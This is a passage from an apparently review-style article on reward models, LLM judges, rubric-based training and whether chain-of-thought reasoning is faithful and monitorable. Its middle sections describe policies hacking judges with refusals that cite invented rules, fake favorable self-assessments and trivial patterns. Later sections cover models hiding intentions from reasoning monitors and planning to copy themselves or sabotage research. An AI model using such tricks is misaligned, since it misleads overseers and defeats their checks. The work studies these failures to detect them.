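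That contrast is weak evidence that judges can handle correctness but not taste, because their advantage on the reasoning task came mostly from having the reference answer. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, average accuracy on that task fell to 55%, slightly below the 58% on creative writing. The comparison is imperfect because one task asks for a verdict on a single text and the other for a choice between two.

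Some judges also did badly because they favored whichever text came first, or whichever came second. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that picks the same position twice is right once and wrong once. If this happens on a share $i$ of the pairs, and the judge is right on a share $c$ of the others, its accuracy is

$$\frac{i}{2} + (1 - i)\,c.$$

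DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% of the pairs and had an accuracy of 58.4%. By this formula, it agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the pairs where its choice was stable. Those may have been the easy pairs, but the judge's choices evidently reflected the annotators' preferences to some extent. Position bias can't explain every low score, because Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on only 10.6% of the pairs and agreed with the annotators on about 57% of the rest.

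### Reward models trained on readers' votes

If reward models fail at taste because their training pairs were mostly about errors, training them on pairs about taste should help. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. It used 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

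Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The winner also had to be the more recent story, so it could not have won just by being visible for longer. Because the winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs, the researchers removed pairs until this was true of only half.

An 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model trained on these pairs chose the more popular story 78% of the time. Among judges without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, and a Llama model of about the same size as the reward model scored 58%. A generative reward model that named the winner immediately was about as accurate as the scalar one. Training it to write out its reasons first, using explanations from GPT-4.1, lowered its accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what *Beyond Correctness* would suggest.

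The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule leveled off at 65%. When trained on over a million pairs that followed the rule but were not balanced for length, it reached 70%, but its scores strongly favored longer stories.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's learned preferences applied to new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. In the 2026 version of the paper, crowd-workers preferred the model's top pick to its bottom pick 56.4% of the time. That is a modest result for a choice between the top and bottom of 64, although the paper does not report how often the workers agreed with one another. In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test.

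In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from training on stories. In their test, a model picks the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25%. The two Skywork reward models scored 31% and 33%, and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% as an ordinary judge and 75.0% after training on about 100,000 story pairs.

Part of that gain may come from learning other language models' preferences. Four language models voted on most of the test labels before people checked them, and a language model labeled roughly half the training pairs. But Xia and colleagues ran a second test in which people ranked 16 stories for each prompt. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, the trained models picked the inferior story less than 30% of the time.

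### Architecture, training data or labels

A scalar model reached 78% on LitBench, so the scalar architecture is not the main problem. Reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench. On Chen and colleagues' sample, turning it on raised Qwen3-32B's score from 61.6% to 63.9%, a small gain that could be due to chance. The largest scalar model tested on WritingPreferenceBench did no better than the smaller ones, so size doesn't explain the failure either.

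Training data explains much more, since the same base models improve by 20 points or more once they learn from pairs in which people chose the better story. General preference data apparently contains too few such pairs, or too many in which an error determines the choice. Data made for writing can have this fault too. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes a writing reward model whose losing examples come from dropping some of the requirements in the instructions, so the model could learn to check requirements without learning to recognize good prose.

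But better data of this kind has not given reward models a general sense of good writing. Fein and colleagues tested their best LitBench model on five other sets of writing judgments, mostly about edited drafts by language models. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth, and overall it was right on 2,463 of 4,736 pairs, or 52%. In the other direction, WQRM, a reward model trained on experts' edits, scored 24% on Xia and colleagues' test, about the same as guessing. Each model had learned one group of readers' preferences about one kind of text. The experiments don't show whether the change of readers or the change of text mattered more, because both changed at once.

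More training data therefore cannot solve the problem with the labels by itself. Reddit voters, professional editors and ByteDance's annotators may all judge competently and still disagree, but a scalar model that sees only the text has to give it the same score for every reader. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user would prefer, and the best model it tested scored below 76% in every domain. A developer who wants a reward model for stories, or for advice to the siblings about their mother, has to decide whose judgments it should learn, and a high score on RewardBench doesn't help with that decision.

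## What happens when models are trained against a judge or a rubric

Benchmarks for reward models and LLM judges consist of texts collected in advance. During training, the model writes new texts and changes them in whatever way raises its score. A mistake too rare to affect a judge's benchmark accuracy can therefore end up affecting most of its verdicts during training.

Suppose a judge makes only one kind of mistake, which is to accept answers that contain nothing except a claim to be correct. The original model writes one answer in a thousand this way, so the judge is 99.9% accurate on its output. Ordinary answers earn a reward half the time. If each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the odds of an empty answer double every round. After $t$ rounds, the share $p_t$ of empty answers satisfies

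$$\frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = \frac{2^t}{999}.$$

After ten rounds, empty answers make up 51% of the output and the judge's accuracy has fallen to 49%, although the judge hasn't changed. Real training follows this pattern less neatly, partly because ordinary answers also improve.

Learned reward models have a further problem, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes as extrapolation. A reward model learns from a finite set of texts. As training continues, the policy (the model being trained) writes text less and less like that set, until the reward model has to score writing unlike anything it learned from. Its performance on a benchmark of ordinary texts is weak evidence of how well it will score that writing.

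### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022, in the experiment where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimized against the proxies. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root $d$. They tried two kinds of optimization. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold reward followed a slightly different curve in each case:

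$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

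Larger proxies and more preference data both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Many developers penalize the policy for moving away from the original model. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to methods that train on preferences directly. The same rise and fall appears there, even without a separate reward model.

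How far a developer can safely go depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of possible replies is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy at KL divergence $K$ from the original, trained on $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

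$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given reply is relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, and the policy can do no better than to pick the best relevant one. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Ignoring constants, a developer who wants to double the possible gain must raise $M$ to the fourth power, which means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

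In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The gold model supplied the labels, so the only label errors were random ones that the researchers added in some runs. Human raters, by contrast, can share biases that make their errors non-random.

### A trick that also worked on the gold judge

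Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with LLM judges. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored replies to a broad mix of prompts from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on these scores. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

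The table shows how well six of the judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test, and what happened when policies trained against them. An agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed test | Policy's gold score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
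| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Fell after an early rise |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement had rubrics, but policies still hacked it. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. In every case, the policy ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the judge it was trained against. Policies took longer to hack larger judges without reasoning, and penalizing distance from the original model did not prevent the hacking.

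Imitating the gold judge's reasoning didn't solve the problem, because the high scores came from the refusals described earlier, which cited invented rules. The most successful policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also added text written to look like a favorable assessment of its reply. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. The researchers had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs and had already added warnings to the gold judge's instructions, but neither the warnings nor further changes to the instructions helped.

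The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each reply with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of replies, scored 90.8%. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, so the weakness was not limited to gpt-oss-120b.

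Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. But imitating the gold judge may also have given the small judges its weaknesses, so that a trick that worked on a small judge also worked on the gold judge. When a judge's weaknesses differ from the gold judge's, policies trained against it learn tricks that the gold judge can recognize. If this is right, imitation made the hacking harder to detect without making it less severe.

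A falling gold score is good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising one is much weaker evidence of its absence, because the policy can fool the gold judge too. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the outputs, which was enough because a refusal is obviously a bad response to a request for a short story. Reading would have been less conclusive if the policy had learned to give fluent but empty advice about the care home.

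### Mistakes in applying a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with many narrow ones, which should leave a judge less room for error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works for questions in medicine and science. An LLM, called the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion $k$ and records $g_k = 1$ if it does and $g_k = 0$ if not. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The reward is

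$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care and −2 for needless jargon. An answer that names the diagnosis, omits the urgent-care advice and avoids jargon earns $(5 + 2)/10 = 0.7$.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps they had a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark answers against the same rubrics. They looked at the criteria that the verifier now counted as met but hadn't 25 steps earlier, and calculated

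$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much as the original policy did.

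In a typical verifier error, the rubric requires the answer to recommend a blood test and explain why it is needed, the answer only recommends the test, and the verifier gives full credit. Errors like this, where the answer meets only part of a criterion, made up 36% of the 53,447 classified cases. In another 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many exploited errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in similar proportions for both.

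Some real improvement remained despite the exploitation. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

The strong verifier here is the same model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge, which a policy learned to deceive. Specific criteria may have helped prevent that here, because a refusal fails almost any criterion about content. But the gold scores in the earlier experiment rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and the rubric training ended before step 500, so a policy trained for longer might still have learned to deceive the strong verifier. This comparison is rough because the steps were not the same size in the two experiments.

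Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the reference panel's members with medical and science experts and obtained macro-F1 scores of about 79% to 81%, in the range of agreement between human experts. The strong verifier scored 80% on the same test and the weak one 75% to 76%. In the main data, each panel member matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. These are different measures on different answers, but the models may agree partly because they share errors. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the exploitation rate conservative, but it can't correct an error that all three make.

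A developer without such a panel needs another way to tell when to stop training. One proposed signal uses only the policy. The policy writes an answer after seeing the rubric, and the signal measures how much less likely it would have been to write that answer without the rubric. This difference shrinks as training succeeds. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak verifier's score kept rising until the end or close to it. The signal can show when the policy stops getting better at following the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good.

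### What a rubric leaves out

Even a verifier that applied a rubric perfectly would reward some bad answers. Suppose a medical rubric gives points for mentioning three symptoms and for advising the user to see a doctor. An answer could earn every point while also recommending a dangerous dose, because no criterion covers the dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. A panel of three judge models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

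| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Listing facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it might mislead. In response, the policy's average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational because they did not train on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline would go away.

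The verdicts without a rubric also depended on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false stayed about the same. Counting errors therefore lowers the scores of longer answers, even though a patient who wants every relevant possibility might prefer them. Some of the decline in "quality" reflects this choice of what to penalize, although few patients would welcome an answer that is nearly three times as long and drifts off topic.

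A stronger verifier still limited the loss of quality. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality, made without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. In practice, errors in applying a rubric overlap with faults that the rubric omits. A more careful verifier can reduce the errors, but covering the omitted faults requires changing the rubric or adding another source of judgment.

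### Training on part of the rubric

A criterion that counts at every step gives the policy a stable target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that a shortcut which satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing. The reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k},$$

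where $s_k$ records whether the judge considers criterion $k$ met and $m_k$ is 1 for the criteria kept at that step and 0 for the rest. The training algorithm compares 16 answers to the same prompt with one another, so all 16 face the same reduced rubric.

The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check answers on two other benchmarks. The table shows Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

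| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600 the science policy had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Training on the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have scored ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Yang and colleagues could find the peak because they consulted a better judge every 20 steps. Dropout is more useful where no such judge exists, or combined with early stopping. Each condition had only one run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

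Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, which weakens random dropout. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time, and this worked better in both subjects and at all three model sizes. An existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group of answers differs most did worse than the full rubric in medicine, at 27.0%, perhaps because the policy is learning to exploit those criteria. None of these methods can add a criterion that the rubric's author left out.

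### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

Developers often test a judge by feeding it worthless answers and counting how many it accepts. This count ignores how often the policy would write such answers. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the prediction uses both quantities:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the policy writes the pattern} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}.$$

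With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of the policy's answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about twice. The policy should learn the first pattern sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

The researchers tested this on math problems, where the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and a hidden rule-based checker recorded whether the answer was correct. They used 14 known patterns, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote these, so they added examples to its earlier training. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the judge's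 highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

One comparison shows that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how safe it is to train against. A judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, and the policy exploited that judge in all three runs on hard problems. A judge with 93.3% accuracy accepted the brace on 13%, and the policy exploited it in one run of three.

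All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers at a time, and if the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, each accepted answer strengthens the policy's behavior in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Training gives an accepted answer a weight of about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 65%. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore has more influence when genuine successes are rare. The same could happen on difficult open-ended tasks, at least where training compares answers with one another in this way.

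The predictions cover only the first loophole, and only patterns the researchers already knew about. In several runs, another pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first. On open-ended tasks, a developer could run the same audit for blatant tricks, since a lone brace is a bad answer to any question. Flattery would be harder to audit, because the developer could count flattering answers and how often the judge rewards them, but would also need to know which of those rewards a better judge would have withheld.

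### How reward hacking differs in code and math

Much of this also happens on checkable tasks. The trick that worked on gpt-oss-120b closely resembles the fake judge comments that Kenton and colleagues' model inserted into its math solutions, and Lyu and colleagues also produced their hacking on math. The vulnerability comes from using a language model as the judge, whatever the task. Checking the final answer exactly removes the vulnerability, and this is possible for most math problems but not for advice.

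Automatic checks in coding also have loopholes, and the policy seems to find them in a similar way. Lyu and colleagues cite a coding experiment in which cheating came back during reinforcement learning even though it made up only 1% of the examples in earlier training. In another, when the cheating emerged depended on how often the model cheated at the start and how hard it was to earn a reward honestly. The same two factors mattered in Lyu and colleagues' own experiment. Open-ended tasks differ from coding in degree, probably giving a policy more errors to exploit because every criterion needs interpretation.

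Test suites miss cases, just as rubrics do. When someone finds an input that crashes the program, nobody disputes that it is a bug, and the developer can add a test. But a developer who notices that a model's answers are getting longer has to decide whether that is a fault, and reasonable users may disagree. Fixing a rubric therefore sometimes involves a choice about values, which fixing a test suite usually doesn't.

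The clearest qualitative difference between math and open-ended tasks is how researchers detect hacking. In math, an answer key shows when the judge's scores diverge from correctness, and it also showed that debate training delayed this divergence. The experiments with rubrics and general prompts had only other language models for comparison. When those models disagree with the training judge, researchers still have to work out which is wrong, and when they all agree, the policy may have hacked all of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known bias in the judge, but then they are studying a loophole they created.

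## Whether written reasoning is faithful when there is no right answer

When developers can't trust a judge's score, they can read a model's written reasoning to see how it reached its answer. This helps only if the reasoning is faithful, and researchers have mostly tested faithfulness on exam, factual and math questions. In 2026, several teams ran similar tests on moral dilemmas, short stories and decisions about applicants. They often found that something had influenced a model's choice without appearing in its reasons. This also happens on exam questions, and few experiments compare the two kinds of task directly.

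### Three tests and what they assume

The hint test adds a clue to the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the clue admits it. In one version, used in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the clue is a few lines of code that look like leaked grading software and accept only answer B. If the model switches to B on a chemistry question and justifies its choice with chemistry alone, its reasoning is unfaithful. To conclude this, a researcher has to know that the answer changed and that the clue was not a good reason to change it.

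Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they showed models examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then leaned toward (A) on new reasoning puzzles and wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern. On questions that invite social stereotypes, models gave stereotyped answers and justified them with other details.

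A second approach keeps the question the same and changes the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One of their multiple-choice problems says that 30% of an invented people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, then asks what share of the whole people has at least four. The model multiplies the two figures and picks 7.2%. The researchers cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already picks 7.2% with no reasoning, the written steps did not produce the answer. They also had another model insert a mistake, changing 24% to 20%. The first model continued from there, arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%, so it had evidently used the written steps.

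Like the hint test, both versions need a short list of distinct answers. Lanham and colleagues also caution that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful. A model could choose an answer immediately and then accurately describe its reasons.

The third test uses pairs of reversed questions, with no hint and no editing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 frontier models on 4,834 such pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a certain salt flat in Argentina, and also when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. It compared hemispheres to answer the first question, but argued in the second that "south of" means little for places so far apart.

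A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors followed its general lean toward yes or no on similar questions. The share of pairs that were unfaithful was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording may affect which facts a model recalls, which could produce the same pattern without rationalizing.

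The reversal test works only if giving the same answer twice is a contradiction, and the researchers removed pairs where it wasn't. That filter would remove many moral questions, because a consistent adviser could say that moving the mother into a care home is acceptable and so is keeping her at home. *OMIT the Action* (2026) presents moral dilemmas to models in several framings and avoids this problem by requiring a yes or no and forbidding hedges. That makes the answers comparable, but it rules out "it depends", which may be the most accurate report of the model's view.

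### How much answers depend on the written steps

Lanham and colleagues summarized the truncation test with the area over a curve. If $m(x)$ is the share of answers that match the final one when the model has seen a fraction $x$ of its reasoning, the area is

$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - m(x)\right) dx,$$

or the average chance that cutting the reasoning short changes the answer. It varied enormously among tasks, even though all of them were multiple-choice.

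| Task | Average chance that a cut changes the answer | Accuracy gained from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 44% | 15.3 |
| Logic questions from a civil-service exam | 26% | 1.0 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 3.8 |
| Completing everyday texts | 12% | −4.7 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 11% | 4.4 |
| Easy school science | 2% | 0.8 |

The model relied most on its written reasoning in algebra, where it did badly without that reasoning. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks, and models of a given size relied on it less for easy sums than for hard ones. So reliance varies by subject partly because the model can solve more of the problems in some subjects without writing out its reasoning. But the logic questions show that reasoning can change many answers without improving them. On an open-ended task, nobody can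 measure whether reasoning improves accuracy, and the lack of a known benefit would not show that the reasoning had no effect.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of model performance with and without written reasoning from 110 papers. Asking for written reasoning raised average performance by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. In the paper's own tests, as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. Written reasoning did help on a set of moral questions within MMLU, but each of those asks for two separate judgments, which the model has to combine.

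These results fit Leike's guess that the labeled open-ended tasks he had worked with gain nothing from reasoning. But they mostly concern models prompted to write out their reasoning, and developers have since trained models to reason at length. Even those models often settle on an answer early. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers could extract the final answer to MMLU questions from the model's internal state at the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On harder questions, the internal state and the text progressed more closely together.

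Even on hard questions, some of the written reasoning is unnecessary for reaching the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that on difficult benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning once the answer had stabilized, which shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of performance. A supervisor reading the later part of such reasoning would be reading an explanation that no longer affected the answer.

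Hint tests on reasoning models show the same limits. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues inserted hints into MMLU questions and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both acknowledged them less often on GPQA, the harder set. Harder questions need more reasoning, but a hint lets the model skip it. Young later found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 other tests of open models, including a new run of DeepSeek R1, so 25% is not typical of every model.

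How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on its form. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged correct equations given as hints more than 80% of the time on two math datasets. A model has to work through an equation to benefit from it, which puts the equation in the text. By contrast, Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned fewer than 2% of helpful hints on logic puzzles but 94.6% of harmful ones.

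Faithfulness may also be worse when a model is unsure. On multi-step math and factual questions, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers were more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning was less faithful when the model's initial belief was weak. Reasoning might therefore be less faithful on contested questions, though models can be confident about those too.

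### The argument from necessity

The best reason to expect useful written reasoning on hard math is that the model needs it to solve the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases this argument on how a transformer, the usual type of language model, works. A transformer processes each word or part of a word through a fixed stack of layers. Later words can use earlier results, but a result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes something down and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

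Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that need to think out loud and models that only tend to. Training could break a habit of writing down intentions, but a model that needs the text as working memory can't stop writing without losing the ability to do the task. They add that people can currently read this text because models learned to use language from human writing, and that it might become unreadable after much more reinforcement learning.

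A supervisor can use incomplete reasoning to catch dangerous actions, as long as the text reveals the misbehavior. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this property, monitorability, from faithfulness. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated experiments in which models had concealed their bad behavior, but made the behavior hard enough to require reasoning, and the models then exposed it in their text. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

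Two OpenAI papers report similar findings. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor was better at catching models exploiting flaws in their training tasks when it read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could infer facts about a model's behavior from the model's reasoning, such as whether a change to the prompt had affected the answer. Most frontier models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. These tests require a known fact about what the model did, but not a right answer to the user's question, so researchers could extend them to advice.

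None of this is very reassuring about tasks that a model can do without written steps, such as advising the siblings, grading an essay or choosing the better of two stories. On those tasks, the model's explanation need not match what produced its verdict. Fein and colleagues' story judge was more accurate when it named the winner without first giving reasons.

*MoReBench* (2025) argues against treating moral questions this way, because identifying the relevant considerations, weighing them and reaching a coherent conclusion arguably takes working memory. The argument is plausible for a long case with many people and conflicting duties, but weaker for the short dilemmas that researchers mostly use, where a model may have seen hundreds of similar cases in training.

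Defenders of monitoring can also reply that causing the worst harms is a different kind of task from giving advice. To copy itself to another computer or sabotage a research project, a model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection, and Korbak and colleagues think such plans probably need extended reasoning. If so, evidence from hard math is more relevant to catching those plans than evidence from moral dilemmas, even if the planning is open-ended.

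That reply applies better to a model's plans than to its judgments. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions require little reasoning, and that the number will grow as developers give models more responsibility. For example, a model reviewing safety experiments could be slightly too generous to each one without planning anything. A model may also write out the reasoning it needs but omit the incriminating part. Researchers can learn little about such omissions from math, because a model seldom has a motive to hide a calculation. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) gives this as its reason for using moral stories instead.

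### Tests on moral choices

If moral verdicts depend heavily on written reasoning, switching it off should change many of them. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, ranging from trolley problems to predictive policing, with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model responded to each scenario three times in each mode, giving a verdict and naming the ethical theory behind it. Madur then compared the most common responses between modes.

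| Model | Verdict changed | Stated theory changed | Average reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Verdicts rarely changed, and all five models changed their stated theory more often. We would expect this if a model settles on a verdict and then finds a theory to fit it. But some of the changes are noise, since a model's stated theory varied among its three attempts on 4 to 22 scenarios even with the mode held fixed. Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning are only a sentence or two, so its stability is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

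Madur picked 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them with reasoning off. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed with reasoning off, and 6.7 agreed with reasoning on. Because the scenarios were selected for disagreement in the first run, a second run would probably have shown more agreement even with reasoning still off.

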